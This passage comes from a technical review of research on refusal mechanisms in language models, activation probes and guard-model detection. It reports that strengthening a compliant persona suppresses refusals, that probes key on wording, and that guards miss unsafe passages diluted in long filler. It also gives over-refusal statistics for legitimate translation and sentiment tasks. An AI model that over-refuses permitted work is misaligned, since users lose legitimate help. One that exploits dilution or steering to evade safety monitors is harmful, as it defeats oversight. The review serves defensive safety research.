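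Reblitz-Richardson also tested what information refusal depends on, using matched pairs of requests, such as one about embezzling an employer's money and one about managing it honestly. The experiment copied activations from one request into the other, but only along directions associated with moral content, and measured how much of the effect of a full copy remained. The table gives the share that remained for the model's refusal signal and for a separate signal that reflects its moral judgements.

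| Model | Refusal, harm direction only | Refusal, moral directions | Moral judgement, moral directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 33% | 24% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59% | 85% | 79% |

In OLMo, an open model from the research institute Ai2, adding moral directions beyond harm made no difference to refusal, although the model used them for moral judgements. In Llama, refusal depended on a much broader range of moral content. If this difference holds up, the same missing cue could affect refusal in one model and not in another. The OLMo result comes from 42 pairs, and the uncertainty interval for the gap between judgement and refusal includes zero. OLMo also refuses few harmful requests, about 17% at the highest severity tested, so its refusal signal may be a poor guide to models that refuse reliably.

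### Whether over-refusal shares the direction of harmful refusal

If mistaken refusals and correct ones used the same direction, weakening that direction would reduce both. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, examined this in Llama-3.1-8B with tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. They count a refusal to classify the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" as a mistake, because the task is legitimate even though the text is alarming.

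Maskey and colleagues computed one direction from harmful requests that the model refused and another from legitimate tasks that it refused, subtracting the same average of answered harmless requests from both. The similarity between the two directions was 0.41 at a late-middle layer, which they call a partial overlap. But subtracting the same average from both creates some overlap by itself. Three unrelated points in a high-dimensional space are roughly the same distance from one another, so the directions from one point to the other two have a similarity of about 0.5. A value of 0.41 is therefore weak evidence of any shared mechanism.

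The hidden states also clustered mainly by task. The five tasks scored 0.45 for how cleanly they separated, on a scale from −1 to 1, while refused and answered prompts within a task scored only 0.17. Over-refused prompts lay close to answered prompts of the same kind, and the direction between the two groups varied by task.

A further experiment tested whether this affects behaviour. Suppressing the general refusal direction reduced over-refusal from 55% to 25%, but it reduced correct refusals even more, from 65% to 20%. An intervention adapted to each task eliminated over-refusal and lowered correct refusals to 30%. The second intervention is more precise, as Maskey and colleagues say, but it still eliminated more than half of the correct refusals.

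The main experiment covers only 48 over-refusals, all from translation and sentiment analysis because the model didn't over-refuse on the other tasks, so it is limited evidence of how the direction varies. A larger set of 3,725 prompts and twelve tasks supports the general point, since the model refused the same text under some task instructions and answered it under others. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found similarities of about 0.25 to 0.39 between the directions for two categories of refusal in Google's Gemma 2. This also counts against a single direction for all refusals.

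Zhao and colleagues' results seem to conflict with this, because their over-refused requests clustered with the refused harmful ones at the end of the input. But their score measures only which of two centres a state is closer to, and a state can move closer to the harmful centre while also moving in a direction specific to its task. The prompts also differ. An XSTest question about killing a process contains no harmful content, whereas a translation task can contain a harmful sentence that the user only wants translated. In the second case, the model may correctly detect harmful content but fail to take the task into account.

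There is also evidence for a shared signal late in processing. *Which Words a Model Fears* found that harm-related words shift the model's internal state at the start of the answer along a common direction, whether or not those words carry the meaning of the request. Moving the state further along this direction steadily increased refusal. Alarming words, and perhaps refusal triggers, could therefore cause a refusal even if the model does not represent the whole request as harmful. This is compatible with task-dependent over-refusal if different causes contribute to a partly shared signal.

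### Refusal and the assistant's persona

A model can also represent a request as harmful and form a refusal signal without refusing. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) studied how Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B internally represent the assistant's persona, the character it adopts. Strengthening the representation of a compliant persona almost eliminated refusals of harmful requests in Llama and reduced them by more than half in Qwen.

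The directions for a compliant persona and for refusal are only weakly opposed, with a similarity of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, where −1 would mean exact opposites. When Zhong and Li cancelled the persona's influence in a late layer, Llama's refusal rate returned to 96.8%, close to its original 97.4%. Cancelling a random direction had no effect. Strengthening the refusal signal in the late layers partly restored refusals, but strengthening it early in the network did not.

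They conclude that the model still computes a refusal signal, but that the persona keeps it from affecting the answer. In their account, a model first detects harmful content, then combines the evidence into a refusal signal, and then expresses that signal in its reply. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction belongs to the first stage, the 2024 direction mainly to the second, and the persona effect to the third.

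The division into stages is approximate. Chua and colleagues' results suggest that the first two stages overlap in the middle layers, and Reblitz-Richardson found that Llama settles on a refusal earlier than OLMo does. Zhong and Li artificially changed the activations of two fairly small models, so their experiment shows that a persona representation can block refusal, but not how often this happens in ordinary conversations. Blocking refusal did not always produce a harmful answer. Under the compliant persona, 42% of Llama's replies were real compliance, and 56% were incoherent or only partly usable.

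### What a missed refusal shows about detection

A missed refusal therefore doesn't prove that the model missed the cue. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreak prompts had a low harmfulness score, so the model had apparently not registered the harm, while others kept a high harmfulness score but had a low refusal score. The harmfulness score also stayed almost the same in models further trained to comply with harmful requests, even though they accepted many more of them.

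A model can also start to represent harm only after it has begun answering. Chua and colleagues measured hidden states while models were writing harmful answers. In some cases, the model had not represented the prompt as harmful, but its hidden states during the answer resembled those of other harmful answers. By then the model had already begun to comply, and it usually continued.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that refusal rates can't distinguish a model whose representation of harm has degraded from one that fails to act on an intact representation. A degraded representation needs more or better safety data, but if the representation is intact, the model needs a stronger link between it and refusal. More examples of a cue may do little for a model that already detects it.

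Chua and colleagues tried to strengthen that link. Their training method, HARC, adds a penalty on harmful prompts:

penalty = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_refuse)

Here p_harm is the cosine similarity between the state at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, p_refuse is the cosine similarity between the state at the end of the input and the refusal direction, and m is the minimum that both should reach on harmful prompts. With m = 0.5, a prompt with p_harm = 0.6 and p_refuse = 0.1 incurs a penalty of 0.4, all of it from the low refusal value. On harmless prompts, the method penalises any positive value of either. A similar penalty applies during the first 32 tokens of the answer, so that the model can still refuse when harmfulness registers late.

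HARC reduced the average success rate of four kinds of jailbreak to less than a quarter of its previous level in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and over-refusal fell slightly. The training also included ordinary examples of refusals, so these figures alone don't show how much of the improvement came from the penalty.

Another option is to flag requests by their harmfulness score rather than by whether the assistant refuses, as Zhao and colleagues do with a detector called Latent Guard. Its usefulness depends on whether the score still reflects harm in kinds of text its examples did not cover.

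## Whether activation probes detect meaning or wording

An activation probe may separate harmful prompts from harmless ones by their meaning or only by their wording. Either kind of probe scores well if the harmful and harmless test prompts use different words, so readers can learn little from a high score unless they know which prompts the developers used to train and test the probe.

### Building a probe

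A developer who builds a probe has to choose a layer, a token position and a type of classifier.

Activations in early layers mostly reflect individual words, so developers usually choose a middle or late layer. Tsatsos tests every layer on the training prompts, leaving out one group of prompts at a time, and keeps the layer that best classifies the group left out. Choosing the layer by its results on the test prompts would overstate the probe's accuracy. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer ranged from 12 to 23, depending on which prompts were in the training set.

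Many probes use activations from the last token of the prompt, which can reflect the whole text. Others average activations over several tokens or use those from the end of the user's instruction, which seem to reflect whether the request is harmful more than whether the model will refuse it.

The classifier is usually linear. One common type is the support vector machine (SVM), which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side.

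### Failure on unfamiliar prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested a common probe design, an SVM on the last layer's activations at the last token. They used seven assistants from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They trained each probe on one dataset of harmless prompts and one of harmful prompts. Accuracy was above 98% on held-out prompts from the same two datasets.

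They then tested the probes on three collections that were not in the training data. The table gives the range of accuracy, in percent, across the seven assistants. The harmless training prompts always came from Alpaca.

| Harmful training prompts | Same collections | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100 | 79.2–87.6 | 10.5–30.5 | 12.1–43.4 |
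| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4 | 89.0–95.2 | 0.0–7.5 | 0.4–15.2 |

HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful prompts, so accuracy on them equals unsafe recall. Every probe missed most of these prompts, and one missed every HarmBench prompt.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which count how often each word or short phrase occurs in harmful and harmless training prompts and combine the counts into a probability. On familiar data, these classifiers were 84% to 100% accurate, mostly above 95%. Word and phrase counts alone are therefore nearly enough to separate harmful from harmless prompts in that data. This doesn't prove that the probes use words in the same way, since two classifiers can assign the same labels based on different features.

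### Harmless prompts in a harmful form

In a more direct experiment, Wang and colleagues changed the meaning of prompts but kept their form. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something harmless, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes that had been at least 98.6% accurate on the original prompts were only 8% to 37% accurate on these cleaned versions.

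An accuracy of 8% supports opposite conclusions depending on which label counts as correct for the cleaned prompts. If the correct label is "harmless", the probe flagged 92% of harmless prompts, presumably because of their form. If the researchers had kept the label "harmful", the result would mean that the probe correctly passed 92% of them.

The paper is inconsistent about whether cleaned prompts are labelled harmful or harmless. One passage predicts that a probe that understands harm would score much lower on cleaned prompts, which makes sense only if they are still labelled harmful. A table caption says that accuracy on cleaned prompts stayed high, although the table shows it falling sharply. But the discussion of the results treats low accuracy as harmless prompts mistaken for harmful ones, and the plots show the activations for cleaned prompts close to those for the originals. "Harmless"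 is therefore almost certainly the correct label, which means the probes wrongly flagged between 63% and 92% of the cleaned prompts.

GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench to change their form as well. The probes now correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless. The content was harmless before and after the paraphrase, so the change in classification must come from the wording or sentence form. The experiment did not paraphrase the harmful originals in the same way, which would have been a useful control. If the probes still flagged those paraphrases, they would be using meaning as well as form.

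Wang and colleagues also report false positive rates of 40% to 80% on XSTest's harmless questions, and attribute them to alarming words.

The failures did not depend much on the design of the probe. Logistic regression and a small neural network also did badly on cleaned prompts, with accuracies of roughly 23% to 30%. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all caught less than half of the AdvBench prompts. Even first-layer probes were 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data, although the model has barely begun to combine words there. Results were similar for assistants and their base models, so refusal training made little difference.

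### What the training prompts teach

The experiments show what these probes learned, but they don't show that the models lack a representation of harm. Alpaca consists largely of instructions such as "Give three tips for staying healthy", while ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions. A probe trained on this pair can learn to classify questions as harmful and commands as harmless. Because AdvBench's harmful prompts are mostly commands, such a probe would miss nearly all of them and do worse than random guessing. This fits the near-zero results in the table, though Wang and colleagues didn't test the effect of sentence form separately.

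Sentence form could also explain some of the false positives on XSTest, whose prompts are questions. A probe that associates questions with harm would flag these prompts even without the alarming words. Testing the same probes on harmless questions that lack such words would show how much the words contribute.

Sentence form can't fully explain the results of the cleaned-prompt experiment, because some of its probes were trained on AdvBench and Alpaca, which both contain mainly commands. Those probes may have learned other features of AdvBench's style, such as its stock openings.

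When Wang and colleagues asked three of the assistants whether prompts were harmful, the assistants answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time on Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The researchers conclude that the weakness lies in the probes rather than in the models' comprehension. However, the published comparison doesn't include XSTest or the cleaned prompts, so it doesn't show how well the assistants judge harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

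David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, improve the probe by using the model's ability to classify prompts. They append a short instruction to classify the input and apply the probe at the end of it. They tested this on three open models with 13 benchmarks, each time testing the probe on a benchmark left out of its training. The instruction raised average AUROC by up to about four points, though the gain was small for Qwen3.5-9B, which already did well.

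The meaningless labels "A" and "B" improved the ranking about as much as "malicious" and "benign" did, so the improvement seems to come from asking the model to classify at all. David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects actual harmfulness. They also compare every set of harmful prompts with the same pool of harmless ones, so a probe could do well partly by learning to recognize that pool.

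Good scores on familiar data can also lead to the opposite mistake. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) concludes that safety information is linearly separable in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, because probes on that layer reach F1 scores of 99 on WildJailbreak, 83 on BeaverTails and 84 on Aegis 2.0. But those probes have 12.6 million parameters, whereas a linear probe on 4,096 activations has 4,097, so their scores don't show that a linear boundary is enough. Even a linear boundary that separated the examples perfectly could be detecting a difference in writing style rather than meaning.

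Better training examples can reduce reliance on irrelevant features. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studied probes that detect instructions hidden in an assistant's input. A standard probe flagged a median of 80% of harmless examples that closely matched attacks. A probe that used a different classifier and was also trained on such examples flagged 17%, in applications it had seen during training. Adding these examples to the training data without changing the classifier or layer reduced false alarms from 57% to 22%.

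### Probes and word counts on matched prompts

Tsatsos tested probes on prompts whose alarming words don't reveal whether the prompt is harmful. He divided XSTest into eight groups, each containing harmless and harmful prompts with the same alarming words, and trained a probe on seven groups at a time. The probes beat the best text-only classifier by 0.15 to 0.20 in AUROC on the group left out. Harmless and harmful prompts are both mostly questions, so sentence form is unlikely to explain the difference. This is good evidence that the probes use information beyond vocabulary.

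The advantage was less consistent on new sources. Tsatsos trained probes on all 450 XSTest prompts and tested them on 2,474 others, made up of harmful and harmless prompts from OR-Bench and ordinary instructions from Alpaca. The probes beat the text-only classifiers by 0.03 to 0.20, but they also flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound alarming. He concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm, which seems right.

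He trained these probes on base models, which have not been through refusal training, so a learned tendency to refuse is unlikely to be their main cue. When the probes were applied to chat and reasoning models developed from the same base models, AUROC fell by at most 0.015, even though the direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts had turned by 17° to 35°. Further training therefore preserved most of what the probes detect.

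### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, from their harmfulness score. It averages the score over all layers at the end of the user's instruction and flags the prompt if the average is positive. The score's two cluster centres come from just 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples.

Zhao and colleagues compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B on prompts that each assistant had handled wrongly. The table shows the percentage of these prompts that each detector classified correctly.

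| Assistant | Detector | Harmless prompts the assistant refused | Harmful prompts the assistant accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Llama Guard 3 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
| | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3 | Llama Guard 3 | 50.0 | 37.3 |
| | Latent Guard | 78.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2 | Llama Guard 3 | 50.0 | 59.4 |
| | Latent Guard | 91.6 | 54.6 |

They also tested three kinds of jailbreak on each of the three assistants. Latent Guard did better than Llama Guard 3 in six of the nine comparisons, worse in two and equally well in one. These results support their description of it as comparable or better on these prompts.

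However, the harmless prompts in the table favour Latent Guard. They are XSTest questions, and Latent Guard's own harmless examples came from Alpaca and from XSTest questions that the assistant had answered. Its harmful examples came from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and SorryBench, so it could have learned that prompts in XSTest's style are harmless. Testing it on XSTest's harmful questions would have checked this.

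Zhao and colleagues tested Latent Guard on two unfamiliar collections, and it performed worse. On ToxicChat, the versions for Llama 3 and Qwen2 caught 31.7% and 34.0% of unsafe messages, compared with 47.2% for Llama Guard 3, and they also wrongly flagged more safe messages. On eight categories of harmful text from the OpenAI Moderation set, they caught between 20% and 53%. Many texts in that set are not requests, and the Qwen2 version gave one of its lowest harmfulness scores to an antisemitic conspiracy theory.

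The Llama 2 version caught about 80% or more in every category. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Llama 2 represents different kinds of harm more similarly, which would help the detector generalise. But this version also wrongly flagged 64.7% of safe messages in ToxicChat, so it may simply flag too much unfamiliar text.

Adding only about 50 harmful examples from the OpenAI set raised recall for Llama 3 and Qwen2 to between 83% and 96%. The results don't cover harmless texts, however, so the detector may have learned to flag anything in that collection's style. Testing this would require measuring its false positive rate on harmless texts from the same collection.

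### HERALD

HERALD is a detector that tracks a harmfulness score from layer to layer. Mohammad and Bayazıt (2026), in *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, trained it on WildGuardMix for four assistants with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It works in three steps:

1. At each layer, the researchers compute a direction v = S⁻¹(mean harmful − mean harmless), using the hidden states of the last prompt token. The matrix S measures how much the states vary within each group. Suppose the difference between the means is (4, 3), and the two numbers have variances of 4 and 1 and are uncorrelated. Then v points along (4/4, 3/1) = (1, 3), which gives less weight to the number that varies more among similar prompts.
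2. For a new prompt, HERALD computes the cosine similarity between its state and the direction at every layer.
3. It summarises these similarities in seven numbers, including the final value, how steadily they rise and the layer where they first become high. A neural network with 288 parameters turns the seven numbers into a verdict.

The similarities tend to rise through the layers for harmful prompts and stay flat or fluctuate for harmless ones. Mohammad and Bayazıt interpret the rise as the model's representation of harmful intent gradually becoming clearer. But they fit a separate direction at each layer, so the similarities would also rise if the two groups of prompts became easier to separate by style in later layers.

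HERALD's average F1 on eight benchmarks ranged from 84.7 to 89.3, depending on the assistant. Llama Guard 3, the best of the four guard models compared, scored 87.8. On WildJailbreak, the results show HERALD beating every guard only with OLMo 2, by 98.4 to 96.9 for the best guard, although the text claims it did so with all four assistants. WildJailbreak also shares a source with HERALD's training data. On 412 prompts chosen to differ from that data, HERALD scored 95.7 and Llama Guard 3 scored 94.8.

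Following the score across layers adds little. The OLMo 2 version still averaged 87.8 using only the last layer's value, 1.5 points lower. Wang and colleagues also probed the last layer, which makes the two studies easier to compare. Both tried an SVM on the last token's activations in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues' probes caught 29.0% or 7.5% of HarmBench, depending on the training data. Mohammad and Bayazıt's version averaged an F1 of 83.6 on their eight benchmarks, which include HarmBench. Detection rate and F1 are different measures, but the gap is so large that the training data is the most likely cause. WildGuardMix contains several kinds of prompt, including harmless lookalikes, so fewer simple differences in style separate its classes.

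HERALD did worse when trained on a narrower source. Trained only on Aegis, it had an F1 of 84.9 to 88.6 on HarmBench for three assistants, 9 to 13 points lower than when trained on WildGuardMix. This drop is larger than the 4 to 8 points that the paper's text reports for these tests, but much smaller than the failure Wang and colleagues found.

HERALD's results still don't establish that it detects meaning. Question words and command verbs also predict the labels in WildGuardMix, so HERALD could be relying on them, and Mohammad and Bayazıt don't compare it with a word-count classifier trained on the same data. Its low false positive rate, under 1.5% on average, was measured on ordinary instructions, exam questions, maths and code, which contain few requests that sound alarming. HERALD also uses hidden states from the end of the input, where Zhao and colleagues found that they cluster by whether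 the model refuses. Some of its signal may therefore reflect whether the assistant is about to refuse, which would make it less useful for catching harmful requests that the assistant wrongly accepts.

### What a decisive test would need

The main studies differ in what they trained on, where they measured activations and how they tested the result:

| Study | Training prompts | Activations | Test with alarming words | Main measure |
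|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | One harmless and one harmful collection | Last token, last layer | XSTest, harmless only | Accuracy |
| Zhao and colleagues | 200 prompts from several collections | End of instruction, all layers | XSTest, harmless only | Accuracy |
| Mohammad and Bayazıt | WildGuardMix | Last token, all layers | XSTest, harmless and harmful | F1 |
| Tsatsos | XSTest | Average of last eight tokens, one layer | XSTest and OR-Bench | AUROC |
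| David and Fomin | All benchmarks except the one tested | End of an added instruction, late layer | None | AUROC, recall at a 1% false positive rate |

A decisive test would use *counterfactual pairs*, texts that match in topic and wording but differ in intent and therefore in label. The pairs should include both questions and commands, so that neither form predicts the label. They should also come from a source not used to train the probe, because a probe trained on XSTest can learn features specific to XSTest's pairs. Tsatsos comes closest to this test, with matched wording in one experiment and unseen sources in another.

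The test also needs a fixed false positive rate, because accuracy doesn't distinguish a probe that can't separate harmful prompts from harmless ones from a probe whose threshold no longer fits. If every score drops on a new source, a probe may miss nearly all harmful prompts at its old threshold while still scoring them higher than harmless ones. We can't tell from Wang and colleagues' accuracy figures whether this happened. David and Fomin cite earlier work in which AUROC fell by only 8 to 16 points on unseen datasets, so part of the collapse may come from the threshold. AUROC avoids this problem but is a poor guide to performance at the strict thresholds that operators need. In David and Fomin's experiments, naming the real classes in the added instruction improved recall at a 1% false positive rate but barely changed AUROC.

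Researchers could therefore set the threshold twice, once on harmless prompts from the training sources and once on harmless prompts from the new source. Recall at the first threshold is what an operator would get without recalibrating the probe. Recall at the second shows whether the probe still tends to score harmful prompts above harmless ones. Researchers should also test a classifier that uses only the counts of each word, at the same false positive rates. If the probe caught many more of the harmful texts than this classifier did, vocabulary could not explain the difference.

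## Why detection weakens in long inputs and how it is restored

Most of the tests described so far use short texts. XSTest's prompts average about eight words, and those in WildGuardMix's test set about 75. In practice, a guard model may have to check a long document, a code repository, or the thousands of words that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Only a small part of such an input may be unsafe. The *needle share* is the fraction of an input's words that are in its unsafe passage. If that passage is 100 words long, the needle share is 40% in a 250-word text and about 0.3% in a 32,000-word text.

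### How much recall guard models lose

Chen and colleagues, who also defined the logit margin, measured how detection changes as the needle share falls. They took labelled passages from 17 safety benchmarks and surrounded each with neutral filler from English Wikipedia to make texts of eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words. Their published totals work out to 1,100 unsafe and 800 safe passages at each length. Each passage appears once with random filler and once with filler on a related topic. The filler is harmless, so each text has the same correct label as its passage.

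They tested 13 guard models in 15 configurations, because two versions of Qwen3Guard each ran in a strict and a loose setting. The table shows unsafe recall (%) for eight of the configurations. The last column gives the percentage-point change, from the shortest length to the longest, in the share of safe texts that the guard correctly passed.

| Guard model | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 | Safe texts passed |
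|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 83.73 | 81.59 | 81.27 | 78.59 | 68.91 | −1.19 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.86 | 89.23 | 86.95 | 74.41 | 50.32 | +10.62 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 88.36 | 78.45 | 63.32 | 50.18 | 44.50 | +7.63 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict | 87.86 | 84.55 | 79.95 | 62.82 | 33.45 | +10.50 |
| Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 64.41 | 47.27 | 17.09 | 21.68 | 25.09 | −7.13 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.14 | 37.73 | 25.86 | 15.68 | 14.50 | +6.13 |
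| Llama Guard 4 12B | 55.50 | 25.05 | 9.09 | 6.95 | 7.27 | +6.00 |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.36 | 76.32 | 13.73 | 2.27 | 0.09 | −26.81 |

Across all 15 configurations, unsafe recall fell by an average of 50 percentage points. WildGuard did worst, catching 1,900 of 2,200 unsafe texts at the shortest length but only two at the longest. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard, an open guard model from OpenAI, lost only 15 points. Chen and colleagues don't explain why it held up so well. Both it and GuardReasoner reason before giving a verdict, but GuardReasoner lost 44 points, so reasoning first isn't enough alone to prevent a large drop.

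Recall does not decrease monotonically in every row, although the paper says it does. Nemotron Safety Guard V2's recall rose from 17.09% at 4,096 words to 25.09% at 32,768, and recall for its successor V3 and Llama Guard 4 also rose slightly at the end. The overall result still holds because, even with these small recoveries, all three guards missed about three quarters or more of the unsafe texts.

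Some of the losses have little to do with judging harm. At the longest length, 39.7% of WildGuard's outputs could not be read as a verdict. Chen and colleagues counted each one as a missed detection if the text was unsafe and a false alarm if it was safe. An operator could notice these outputs and rerun the check, but a confident "safe" on an unsafe text gives no warning.

Eleven of the 15 configurations correctly passed a larger share of safe texts as the texts got longer. (The paper's text reports an average fall of 1.3 points, but the values in its table average to a rise of 1.3.) These guards became more likely to output "safe" whatever the passage contained, so a lower threshold for long texts might recover some of the lost recall. Comparing AUROC across lengths would show whether it could.

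### Separating dilution from length

Adding filler lowers the needle share, the fraction of the text taken up by the unsafe passage, but it also makes the text longer, and length may cause errors of its own. For example, the input may be longer than the model can process properly. To separate the two effects, Chen and colleagues made a second set of texts by repeating the unsafe passage until the text reached the target length. The needle share in these texts is 100% at every length, so only the length changes.

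| Text | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unsafe passage in filler | 76.04% | 25.10% | −50.94 |
| Unsafe passage repeated | 85.41% | 67.50% | −17.91 |

The averages in the upper row match those of the 13 guard models with Qwen3Guard in its strict setting. If the effects of length and dilution are additive, length accounts for about 18 of the 51 points lost and dilution for the other 33.

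The split is only approximate. In a text made of a hundred copies, a guard that has trouble with some part of the input can still detect a copy elsewhere. The control may therefore underestimate the effect of length. But a text that repeats itself a hundred times is also unusual, which may cause some of the errors. Dilution is still probably the larger cause, because the gap between the two kinds of text grew from 9 points to 42.

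Recall also fell as the unsafe passage made up less of the text. For prompts, it was 73.7% when the passage made up at least half of the text and 31.7% when it made up less than 0.5%. For responses, it fell from 83.5% to 33.6% between the same two groups. But the texts with the smallest unsafe shares are also mostly the longest, so these figures don't separate the effect of dilution from that of length, whereas the repeated texts do. Varying the length of the unsafe passage within texts of a fixed length would be a useful test.

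Recall also declines with filler other than Wikipedia text. In a test of six of the guards on a smaller sample, mean unsafe recall fell as inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words. It dropped from 68.7% to 27.3% in real chat conversations, from 83.7% to 49.0% in program code, and from 71.7% to 38.7% in Chinese text. These losses of 33 to 41 points are smaller than the 50 points the same six guards lost with English Wikipedia. Each figure seems to be based on about 50 unsafe texts, so the differences between kinds of filler are uncertain.

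Filler on the same topic as the unsafe passage improved detection slightly, by 1.7 to 4.5 points depending on the length. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the guard's representation of risk active. Related text could also just make the guard more likely to flag any text, safe or unsafe. Comparing false positive rates for related and unrelated filler would test this. Recall also varied with the passage's position, and Lek and colleagues found the same for several guards, so a test that always puts the passage in the same place can be misleading.

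### From attention to the verdict

A guard model computes its verdict at the last token of its input. Information about an unsafe passage has to reach that token through attention. Each attention head gives every token a score s and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

weight of token j = e^(s_j/T) / Σₖ e^(s_k/T)

The weights add up to 1, so each additional token takes weight from the others. The temperature T controls how strongly the weight concentrates on the highest scores. Models normally use a fixed temperature, which is 1 in the example below.

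Suppose an input contains 50 unsafe tokens and f filler tokens, and that a head scores each unsafe token g points above each filler token. The share of attention that goes to the unsafe tokens is

share = 50·e^(g/T) / (50·e^(g/T) + f)

With g = 2, each unsafe token gets e² ≈ 7.4 times as much weight as a filler token, however long the text is. But lengthening the text adds filler tokens and no unsafe ones.

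| Score gap g | Temperature T | Share with 200 filler tokens | Share with 32,000 filler tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 65% | 1.1% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 93% | 7.9% |
| 8 | 1 | 99.9% | 82% |

According to *Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026), attention can single out the right item among n others only if the score gap divided by the temperature exceeds about log n. In this example, the unsafe tokens get more than half of the attention if g/T exceeds ln(f/50), which is 1.4 for the short text and 6.5 for the long one. A gap of 2 is enough for the short text but far too small for the long one. Training on short texts gives the head no pressure to learn a larger gap.

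Chen and colleagues measured the share of attention that goes to unsafe content in six guard models. For the last input token, they added up the attention to the unsafe passage, the filler and the guard's instructions separately, then averaged over all heads and layers. As inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the unsafe passage's share fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the guard. In the texts made of repeated passages, the share going to unsafe content rose.

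A three- to fivefold fall is much smaller than the roughly 57-fold fall in the first row of the table above, partly because real heads have different gaps. A head with a gap of 8 loses little, and an average over equal numbers of heads with gaps of 2 and 8 would fall only from 82% to 42%. Many heads also put much of their attention on the instructions and formatting tokens at every length, so less of it can shift to filler. Unsafe passages also vary in length, and their words don't all get the same score.

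The logit margin fell along with attention. In all six guards, the average margin on unsafe texts with filler was lower at the longest length than at the shortest. In several guards, the margins for many texts fell below zero, where the verdict changes to "safe". Margins for repeated passages showed no general decline, which supports the dilution account but leaves the 18-point loss on those passages unexplained. That loss may come mainly from guards outside these six or from unreadable outputs.

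Chen and colleagues then checked whether attention, margin and recall are still correlated when length is held constant. Across 48 data points, one for each guard at each length, the correlation was 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall. The correlation between margin and recall is expected, because the margin determines the verdict. The other two could partly reflect fixed differences between guards, since the analysis does not control for which guard produced each point.

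### Interventions on attention

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of competing text more directly than a correlation could, by changing what six guards could attend to in texts of about 8,000 to 32,000 words. When they hid everything except the guard's instructions and the unsafe passage, unsafe recall across the six guards rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they instead hid the unsafe passage and left an equal amount of filler visible, the guards flagged only 24.0% of the texts. The guards therefore did better because the competing text was hidden while the unsafe passage stayed visible, not just because the input was shorter.

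The 24.0% flagged were all false alarms, because those inputs contained no unsafe passage. Some of the 47.8% that the guards flagged in the full texts may also have been false alarms that happened to count as correct detections.

The second intervention changed individual heads. A few heads do much of the work of attending to unsafe passages. The most active 5% accounted for between 28% and 52% of all attention to the passage, depending on the guard. To find heads that pick out the passage reliably, the researchers computed a selectivity ratio for each head:

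σ = (attention per unsafe token) / (attention per filler token)

In the first row of the softmax example, σ is 7.4 at both lengths, although the total share falls from 65% to 1.1%. A selective head can therefore still favour the unsafe tokens in a long text, but their total weight is too small to have much effect. The researchers ranked the heads by σ at each of the eight lengths, averaged the ranks, and kept the top 5%. Most of these heads are in the middle and later layers.

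They then multiplied these heads' attention to the unsafe passage by 2, 4 or 8 and rescaled the weights to add up to 1. If 1% of a head's attention is on the passage, multiplying by 8 raises the share to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.99), or about 7.5%. Unsafe recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, respectively. The same change in an equal number of randomly chosen heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

The dose-dependent effect shows that these heads contribute to the verdict. But even the strongest amplification recovered 6.4 points, while hiding the filler recovered 22.5. One likely reason is that the experiment changed attention only at the last token. Information about the passage can also reach that token through other tokens, and filler can dilute attention there too.

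The selective heads mostly exist before guard training. Chen and colleagues compared each guard with the general model it came from and found that the ranking of heads by attention to the passage was similar in both. But at 32,768 words, the share of that attention going to the top 5% of heads was 8 to 20 percentage points larger in the guards. Training on short safety examples therefore seems to strengthen existing heads that retrieve information.

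### Chunked detection

The simplest fix is to divide a long text into chunks and run the guard on each one. Chen and colleagues used chunks of 64, 128, 256 or 512 words without overlap, and labelled the whole text unsafe if the guard flagged any chunk. A harmful 100-word passage that falls inside a 256-word chunk makes up 39% of that chunk, however long the full text is. If a boundary cuts the passage in half, each half makes up about 20% of its chunk. Overlapping chunks would reduce that problem but require more computation.

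Splitting 32,768-word inputs into 256-word chunks raised the six guards' mean F1 from 40.2 to 78.1. On 256-word inputs, the guards scored 82.7 without chunking and slightly lower with every chunk size, so chunking is useful only for longer texts.

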